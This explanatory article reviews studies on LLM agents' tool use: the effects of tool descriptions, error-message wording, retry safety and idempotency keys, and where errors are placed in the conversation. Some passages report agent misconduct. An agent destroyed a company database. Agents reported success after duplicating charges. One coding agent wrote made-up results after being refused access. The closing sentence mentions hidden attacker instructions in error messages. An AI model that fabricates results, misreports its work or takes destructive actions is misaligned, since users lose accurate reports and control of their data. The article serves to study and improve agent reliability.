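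Wording can shift choices even further. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited the descriptions of competing tools. They found that adding one sentence led models to use a tool more than seven times as often, and combining several edits led them to use it more than eleven times as often. The order of the tools also affected the choice. Yet the overall share of correct calls barely changed.

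How often agents select a tool is a poor measure of whether its description has improved their understanding. If five servers do the same job equally well, the agent's choice matters to the developers who want their server used, but not to the user. If one server is worse than the others, a persuasive description can still make the agent pick it, much as clear descriptions led GPT-5 to choose the second-best chess engine.

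### Getting used correctly

Hasan and colleagues tested whether fuller descriptions helped agents finish tasks. They first ran each tool by hand, with at least one request that should succeed and one that should fail. For example, a request for a share price on a single day returned nothing because the tool needs a range of dates. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote a new description of each tool from the original text and the records of these runs. As with the descriptions that agents write for themselves, some of the new information came from using the tools and could not have come from rewording the original text.

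The researchers tested the result on MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six areas such as finance, navigation and web search.

| Model | Success, original text | Success, fuller text | Steps, original text | Steps, fuller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

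Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67.46%. Of the 24 combinations of model and area, 13 improved and four got worse.

The gain was modest, and most tasks still failed. All four models did better in finance, by 15 to 32.5 points. The four declines are weak evidence of harm. Judging from the percentages, three of them amount to one task each. The fourth, GLM-4.5's in web search, was five tasks out of 55, but the researchers had also switched to a different search server, so the descriptions may not have caused it.

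The increase in steps is uncertain for a similar reason. For the first three models in the table, Hasan and colleagues took the results for the original descriptions from an earlier study instead of rerunning the tests. They ran both versions only with Qwen3-Next-80B, which got a shorter form of the new descriptions because of its limited context. Its average number of steps fell by about a quarter, but Hasan and colleagues also report that about three quarters of its tasks took more steps, which is hard to reconcile. Extra steps also aren't necessarily wasted. In one navigation task, an agent took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8.

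A fuller description isn't always better. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full description and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines included the fact that the agent should set the end date a day later than expected, which it would have had trouble guessing. In the section on limits, GPT-4.1 mini had written "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", evidently without resolving the contradiction itself. On navigation tasks, however, the full description did best. The gap in finance is only about four tasks, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the best combination and the full description, so the results support cutting confusing sentences but don't establish which parts to keep.

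### Advice for developers

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, published in September 2025, advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, spelling out what they take for granted, such as special query formats, the meaning of technical terms and how records relate to each other. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. The advice fits the studies of real descriptions, where the missing information is mostly what a developer already knows.

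Anthropic also recommends testing a description on realistic tasks, reading the logs and checking any change on tasks that weren't used to write it. Repeated calls with invalid inputs may mean that the description is unclear. Agents can also comment on a tool, but Anthropic warns that what they leave out may matter more than what they mention. The guidance is based largely on the company's own tools and models. Anthropic credits small changes to descriptions with dramatic improvements but doesn't isolate their effect.

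Developers can also annotate an MCP tool to show that it makes destructive changes. This would address the kind of mistake that destroyed PocketOS's database. The agent in that case said it hadn't read the hosting company's documentation, but agents receive tool descriptions without having to look anything up. An agent may still not act on the warning, and the reliability labels that Yang and colleagues attached to search results had little effect.

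Long descriptions also cause problems when an agent has many tools. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of user feedback on connecting tools through MCP. Some users reported that tools failed because their descriptions were too long. Others complained that MCP instructions took up 40% of prompts of about 11,700 tokens. One remedy is to offer fewer tools. Anthropic suggests replacing functions that list users, list events and create events with one that schedules a meeting. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has about 20 tools, and Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the bar for adding another is high because each gives the model one more option to consider.

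Combining functions means the agent has to guess less about which tools to call and in what order, but it can also hide more from the agent. For example, if a single function finds a free time and books it, the agent can't notice that the week is wrong unless the function returns the details.

### Old habits and new tools

A good tool description helps only if the agent follows it over its learned habits. When Anthropic launched a web search tool for Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. This may reflect an assumption that search engines need the year to find recent pages, though Anthropic doesn't explain the habit. Anthropic steered Claude away from it by improving the tool's description.

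Instructions don't always change which tools an agent uses. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, gave Claude Code a new tool that shows which files in a program depend on one another, and told it in the prompt to call the tool before editing anything. The agent never called it in 51 of 88 trials (58%). It still had its ordinary tools for searching and reading files, and may have fallen back on them out of habit.

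| How the agent could find the files it needed | Trials in which it called the new tool |
|---|---|
| By searching for words in the task | 6 of 27 |
| By following links between files | 0 of 30 |
| Only through dependencies unrelated to the wording | 31 of 31 |

Besides habit, another possible explanation is that the agent may have judged that it didn't need help with the easier tasks. Paipuru suggests that models call the tool only when they sense difficulty. But he had also improved the prompt for the hardest group, partly by putting a checklist at the end, so the prompt may explain the perfect record there.

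An agent that skips the tool could miss files it needs. On the hardest tasks, agents with the tool opened 99.4% of the files they needed, compared with 76.2% for agents without it. Nobody knows whether the tool would have helped with the middle group of tasks, since no agent tried it there. The experiment used one program of about 3,500 lines, and it measured which files the agent opened, not whether its changes were correct. The agent also ignored an explicit instruction, which is a different failure from reading a description and believing something different about the tool.

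A tool's description is most likely to conflict with what a model remembers when a company changes the API. Suppose `limit` used to count records and now counts pages of 100 records. An agent that relies on memory and sets it to 50 gets up to 5,000 records and no error. Search operators can cause the same problem. If a tool treats `site:` as an ordinary word, an agent that uses it as a filter, as in web search, may get poor results and conclude there is little to find.

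To test for this, one could give agents the current description of such a function under its familiar name and under an invented one. If they misused `limit` more often under the familiar name, their old knowledge would be overriding the description. The developer would then do better to rename the parameter `pages` than to add another sentence of explanation.

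## Error messages and what agents do next

Clear parameter names can prevent mistakes, but some calls will still fail. The agent then has to guess, mainly from the error message, what went wrong and what to do next. The message may give a cause, such as an expired login, and suggest a next step. Many MCP servers are thin layers over web APIs built for human developers, and their error messages are still written for people who can open a terminal, edit a settings file or wait a minute, though many agents can do none of these.

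In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all of them state the cause, and 949 also include advice on what the caller should do next. In 477 of those, the advice is right only under conditions the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal. Coding agents classified the messages using a written codebook.

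The mismatch is greatest for credential errors. Of the 67 next steps in these messages, 62 require a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. One reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth". Rate limits cap how many requests a caller may send in a given time. Of the 30 next steps in messages about them, 20 are to wait and retry, but none names the call to repeat.

### A command the agent cannot run

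To see what agents do with such advice, Xu and Wu replayed BFCL tasks up to a certain call, made that call fail, and let the agent continue from the same saved state with different error texts. They used 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven kinds of failure. The five OpenAI models they tested could call the task's tools but had no terminal, clock or browser. They counted a run as a recovery if every service ended the turn in the right state.

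In the expired-credential scenarios, the agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, but its session had expired. It could recover in two calls by logging in again with the same credentials and repeating the failed request. The table shows how often each model recovered.

| Model | Cause only | Cause and terminal command | Cause and name of login tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% |
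| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 84% |

Adding one sentence nearly halved the average. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 68 of its 72 runs with the command. In 48 of those runs, its last message left the user to fix the problem, for example by asking them to sign in, although its tool list included the login tool.

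Xu and Wu call this "literal compliance", meaning that the agent treats the suggested step as the repair and stops when it can't carry out that step. They don't discuss folk theories, and their results fit two explanations. Astra may have had a wrong theory of the service, believing that only the command could restore the session, or it may have had no such belief and simply deferred to a written instruction. One could check for the belief by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the login tool would restore the session.

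According to the paper's title, such messages hurt the most capable agents most. Within the GPT-6 family, the loss grows with size, from 26 points for Luna to 39 for Sol and 69 for Astra. The pattern is less regular across generations, since GPT-6 Luna lost less than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu connect the result with a warning in OpenAI's guidance that Astra can take written boundaries too seriously and hand work back early. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it and covers only one company's models.

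The test also makes giving up look worse than it often is. In the survey, only 12 of the 62 steps came from servers with a tool that could have made the repair. For the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools can do no better than pass the command on to the user. The wording was also artificial, because the command belonged to a Reddit server but agents received it from a support-ticket tool. A real message from that tool would have named a more fitting program.

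A server's developer can fix the message by naming the login tool. Someone who only runs the agent can't rewrite other people's servers, so Xu and Wu tried a filter. They prompted GPT-6 Luna to delete every sentence about what to do next and leave the rest unchanged. This brought recovery back to 82%, and running the same filter over all 949 messages from the survey cost 9 cents. Deleting the command would be a mistake, though, when only the user can run it. A better filter would hide the command from the agent and show it to the user.

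### When the true cause made agents stop

The same filter would be harmful for other failures. The next table shows the average recovery rates for the three kinds of failure in which the agent's call was correct.

| Error text | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| True cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and a right but general step | 84% | 28% | 6% |
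| Cause and a step naming the right tool | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a step naming the wrong tool | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Cause and a step outside the agent's tools | 45% | 0% | 8% |

When agents hit a rate limit, they did far better when the error message was "Operation failed." than when it identified the rate limit. The vague message could mean a brief glitch, and the easiest way to check is to call again. An agent told about the rate limit has good reason to think an immediate retry will fail, and without a clock it can't deliberately wait. Its theory of rate limits, which is correct in general, leads it to stop.

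In this test, however, an immediate retry always succeeded, because Xu and Wu didn't enforce any wait. The agents that got the vague message happened to be right to retry, while the better-informed agents stopped because of a theory that was wrong only in this test. Xu and Wu acknowledge that stopping is consistent with the guidance in the HTTP standards for this kind of error. If the limit had lasted a minute, an immediate retry would have failed, and the vague message would probably have lost most of its advantage.

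The 88% also depends on this feature of the test. The successful message read, for example, "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again". The agents couldn't time a pause, so they presumably just called again. Under a real limit, that would often be too early. The message would have to state when the limit ends, and the agent would need a tool for waiting.

Even so, the gap between 6% and 88% is informative, because "Wait before retrying." also indicates that a retry can work. The longer message names the call and implies that the wait is short, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. Xu and Wu think the instruction to call again is decisive, noting that agents repeated the failed call even when the message named the wrong tool, which produced a recovery rate of 66%. Similarly, the Facebook users planned only with the theories that gave them something to do, and an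 agent with no tool for waiting can't act on an instruction to wait.

When permissions were missing, a retry failed unless the agent logged in again first. No agent recovered after the vague message "Operation failed." or after a message stating the true cause, and "Please re-authorize to continue." helped in only 28% of runs. So leaving out the cause is useful only if the agent's first guess happens to be right. For expired credentials, stating the cause raised recovery by 21 points because it pointed to a tool the agent had already used.

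### When trying again does damage

A retry was harmless in the rate-limit test because the service had never received the rejected call. An agent that reads only "Operation failed." after placing an order can't tell whether the order went through. If it did, a retry would buy the same shares twice.

Li (2026) studied this danger in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden record of everything the services had done showed whether an agent had repeated an action. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the agent could check, for example by listing recent charges. Under instructions to do everything exactly once, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of these cases, while weaker ones did so in 18%.

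Looking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. Suppose a request to charge a customer times out. In one case it never runs, and in the other it runs after a delay of $\delta$. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must send the request again within some time $T$. If new charges take a further time $\lambda$ to appear in the list, both cases look identical to the agent for as long as it is deciding, provided that

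$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

The agent therefore sends the second request in both cases, and the customer pays twice if the first request was only late. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the delay has a known limit. In the experiment, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of such cases. An agent that can't rule out a late request can't safely finish the job alone, but it can still ask a person.

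The service can prevent duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request per label and returns the original result if the label arrives again. This works even if the agent guesses wrongly about the first request, as long as it reuses the label. When every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Without a key, users may not learn of a duplicate in time to undo it, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

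Error messages rarely help an agent judge whether a retry is safe. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) deliberately caused 21 failures on ten public MCP servers, and none of the responses included whether the request was safe to repeat. Mehan avoided tests that might cause damage, so the sample contains no timeouts or half-completed actions, the cases where a server would have the most reason to include this information.

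### Mistakes in the agent's own call

In the other four kinds of failure that Xu and Wu tested, the call itself was wrong, and the wording of the error message had little effect on recovery. The recovery rate for every wording was within four points of the rate for "Operation failed."

| Mistake in the call | "Operation failed." | True cause | Cause and a step naming the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
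| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Non-existent item | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Some mistakes are visible in the call itself. For example, one call passes the text "40 gallons" to a function that takes a number, and another looks up an item with the identifier −999999. The agent has the call, the user's request and the tool's description in its context, so it can compare them and find the mistake regardless of the error message. When a session expires, the call looks normal, and the error message is the agent's only clue.

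But Xu and Wu planted these mistakes, so the agents may never have held the beliefs that would cause them. An agent that has guessed that a room-booking function counts minutes would see nothing odd in a `length` of 60. If the function rejects the call with "Operation failed.", the agent may try another room or time and keep the wrong unit. An error message giving the maximum as eight half-hours would correct the guess. The experiment therefore shows that agents can fix visible slips without help, but it doesn't test whether they can fix mistakes that come from a wrong theory of the tool.

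Error detail matters more when a mistake is harder to find. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted one type error in each of 60 versions of small programs. A type error occurs when code uses one kind of value where it needs another, such as a whole tree where it needs the tree's height. A coding agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then tried to repair each program ten times with each of four kinds of feedback.

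| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% |
| The two conflicting types, usually without a location | 41.7% |
| The conflict and the place where the checker noticed it | 47.8% |
| The conflict and all the code that led to it | 52.8% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, results ranged only from 92.8% to 95.7%, since it could repair nearly everything from the failed tests. More detail also did harm in some cases, which the average doesn't show. On one program, the smaller model succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the short type message and in two of ten with the longest. A long message lists more places where the fault could be, and the agent may start with the wrong one.

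### Structured suggestions and the literal fix

Some services reject requests because of rules that no outsider could know. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, report a pilot with a recipe API that has many such rules. For example, it accepts only certain certified brands of flour in recipes for people with coeliac disease. Agents had up to five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the API responded to mistakes in one of three ways. The generic response said only that the recipe had failed validation. The second explained each problem in plain English. The third added a structured list of suggestions, with named fields that a program can read. The table shows how often each model completed the tasks.

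| Model | Generic error | Explanation | Explanation and structured suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The suggestions raised completion by 36.7 and 40 points on the two Anthropic models. The 13-point gain on gpt-4o-mini could be due to chance. Each figure comes from ten tasks run three times, which gives less certainty than 30 separate tasks would, but the gains on the Anthropic models are large.

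In their subtitle, Canedo and Chethan attribute the agents' successes to structure, but their experiment can't show this because only the structured version contained the literal fix. In the flour task, the English explanation said the recipe needed a specific certified brand, while the structured suggestion named the brand. Agents succeeded in nine of nine attempts with the name and one of nine without it. Agents couldn't work out by reasoning which brand the API's designers had picked, so this task compares agents that had the answer with agents that had to guess it.

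An earlier version of the experiment suggests the same thing. Its English messages also contained the fixes, and the two kinds of message roughly tied. Canedo and Chethan treated this as a leak and removed the fixes from the English messages, but keeping them in both would be a better way to measure the value of structure. The tie isn't clean evidence either, because the task instructions in that version also gave away some answers, which would have helped agents under every kind of message.

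The program that ran the agents also copied the suggested values into the next request before calling the model again, which it could do only with the structured version. Some of the gain may therefore come from the program applying the fix, whether or not the model understood it.

The structured version's advantage disappeared when the English text was enough to work out the answer. Agents succeeded every time with both versions on a task where the message explained that a meringue shouldn't contain baking powder. On a task that scaled a recipe from 4 to 6.5 servings, the explanation alone did slightly better, with eight successes in nine compared with six for the structured version. Some agents with the structured version applied a suggested amount to the wrong ingredient. In a second test, with an invented billing service, all three models completed every task with structured suggestions,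 while plain explanations helped no more than the generic error. Canedo and Chethan warn that they wrote that service's rules as well as designing the method, so the suggestions were very close to an answer key.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports the comparison that the recipe pilot lacks. Models played 50 short text adventures by writing plans of up to four commands. When the game rejected a command, such as an attempt to open a chest that was already open, the model received feedback and wrote a new plan. Each game allowed at most four plans.

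| Feedback after a rejected command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Position and rejected command, in named fields | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus a list of valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same plus a list of valid commands, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

When the content was the same, feedback written as prose and feedback split into named fields led to almost the same success rate. Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands. In a smaller test with 15 of the games, raising the limit from four plans to eight produced no additional wins for either model when the feedback was just the original error message, without the list.

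An error message that lists valid options reduces what the agent has to guess, even if the agent never learns why the first call failed. Many tools fall between a game, which can list every command it accepts, and a search engine, which can't list every query that would find the right page. A room-booking function could return the free rooms when someone asks for an occupied one, and a database could return its column names when a query uses a wrong one.

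Named fields are still useful to the software around the agent, which can't interpret prose reliably. In Mehan's 21 failures, the fields marked 18 as failures but never gave a specific cause, while the text gave the cause in 19. A program that decides whether to retry, log in or stop would need the cause in a field. For a model, a bare code may add little. When Mehan added one to the error, two very small models chose the preferred response no more often than before. Llama 3.2, the better of the two, chose it in 39 of 105 decisions with the code and 42 without.

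### Where the error appears in the conversation

A model receives its context as a series of turns from the user, the model itself and tools. An error message normally arrives in a tool turn. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether moving the message to a different type of turn changes what the agent does. They compared five ways of presenting a failure, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

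| Form | The failed call and its error | Added advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Stay in place | None |
| Advice in the tool turn | Stay in place | After the error message |
| Rewritten request | Removed | In a note, usually at the end of the user's request |
| New turn | Stay in place | In a note in a new user turn after the error |
| New turn without history | Removed | In a note in a new user turn |

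The note restated the failed call and the error. The advice was one fixed sentence for each kind of error. For temporary errors, the advice was that the same call should work on a second try. For fixable errors, it was to use the value named in the message. For permanent errors, such as denied access, it was to stop and tell the user.

With the ordinary form, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. That fits the OpenAI models' tendency not to retry after a rate limit. Advice in the tool turn raised the share of correct responses to temporary and fixable errors to 78.1% on average, and the rewritten request raised it to 99.9%. The advice was identical, so presentation made a difference, but the rewritten request also removed the failed exchange and restated the error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the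 advice's position.

Removing the failed exchange and rewriting the request had a serious side effect in Llama models, which rarely stopped after a permanent error. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary form, 2% with the rewritten request and 100% with a new turn, which adds a user message after the failed exchange. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B called tools in all 60 cases even when the rewritten request included "Do not call any tool again.", but it stopped in 59 of 60 with the new turn. The other models did about equally well with the new turn and the rewritten request, so Woo and colleagues chose the new turn as the safer default.

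These results make it risky to infer an agent's beliefs from whether it retries. Llama 3.1 8B probably had no theory that a forbidden call would succeed on the next attempt, since changing the conversation's layout was enough to stop it from retrying. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides a clearer example from six very small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, that were given a choice of four calls. The probability of choosing the call that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

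Gumaan traced 83% of this effect to the text of the call, which the models tended to copy regardless of what the tool had returned. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed most of the effect. Deleting the attempt led to more repeats than any other method, because the model then had the same context as before and wrote the same call. The problem seems to shrink in larger models. When Woo and colleagues measured something similar in larger models, the record of a failure usually made the same call less likely, but made it more likely in about 12% of cases.

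Woo and colleagues then built the new turn into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine detects errors by their wording and adds the note. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which a tool fails either temporarily or permanently. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Fault | Three 7–8B models, ordinary | With the note | Two 32–70B models, ordinary | With the note |
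|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The gain averaged 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones across both kinds of fault. These gains reflect the combined effect of the note and its advice, since the ordinary version contained neither. ToolMaze also rewards the behaviour that the advice recommends. To pass, a model must call the failed tool again if the fault is temporary, and stop calling tools if it is permanent, even though the original task remains undone.

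Knowing the kind of fault mattered more than where the advice appeared. The engine gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors and no advice for most of the rest. Another version used a program that knew exactly which fault the benchmark had introduced. It beat the engine by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put the advice in the tool turn, which had been the weaker position in most models. A tool's developer often knows whether a failure is temporary and could say so in the error message.

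On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the note made no measurable difference. Success was flat even on the visible failures alone, going from 80.2% to 79.1% for the smaller models and from 77.4% to 77.9% for the larger ones. The overall result is therefore not due to the silent corruption also included in the benchmark's 24 tasks, where a tool returns false data that looks normal and there is no error message for the engine to move. One likely reason is that the engine gives no advice when a tool is missing, which is one of the three visible failures. The score also depends on the final state after a conversation of several turns, so correcting one step may not change it.

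The note's effect on honesty may be more useful than its effect on scores. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent the access it needed for its task. The agent saw the same refusal in every run, but in some runs a note also told it that neither retrying nor changing the inputs would help. Without the note, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs. With the note, it never did this and always reported the refusal.

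The method's advice for temporary errors is that repeating the call should work, which could lead an agent to make the duplicate payments that Li describes. Woo and colleagues recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat, but their engine can't yet check that. Moving an error message into a user turn may also give it more authority, so an agent may be more likely to follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the message.
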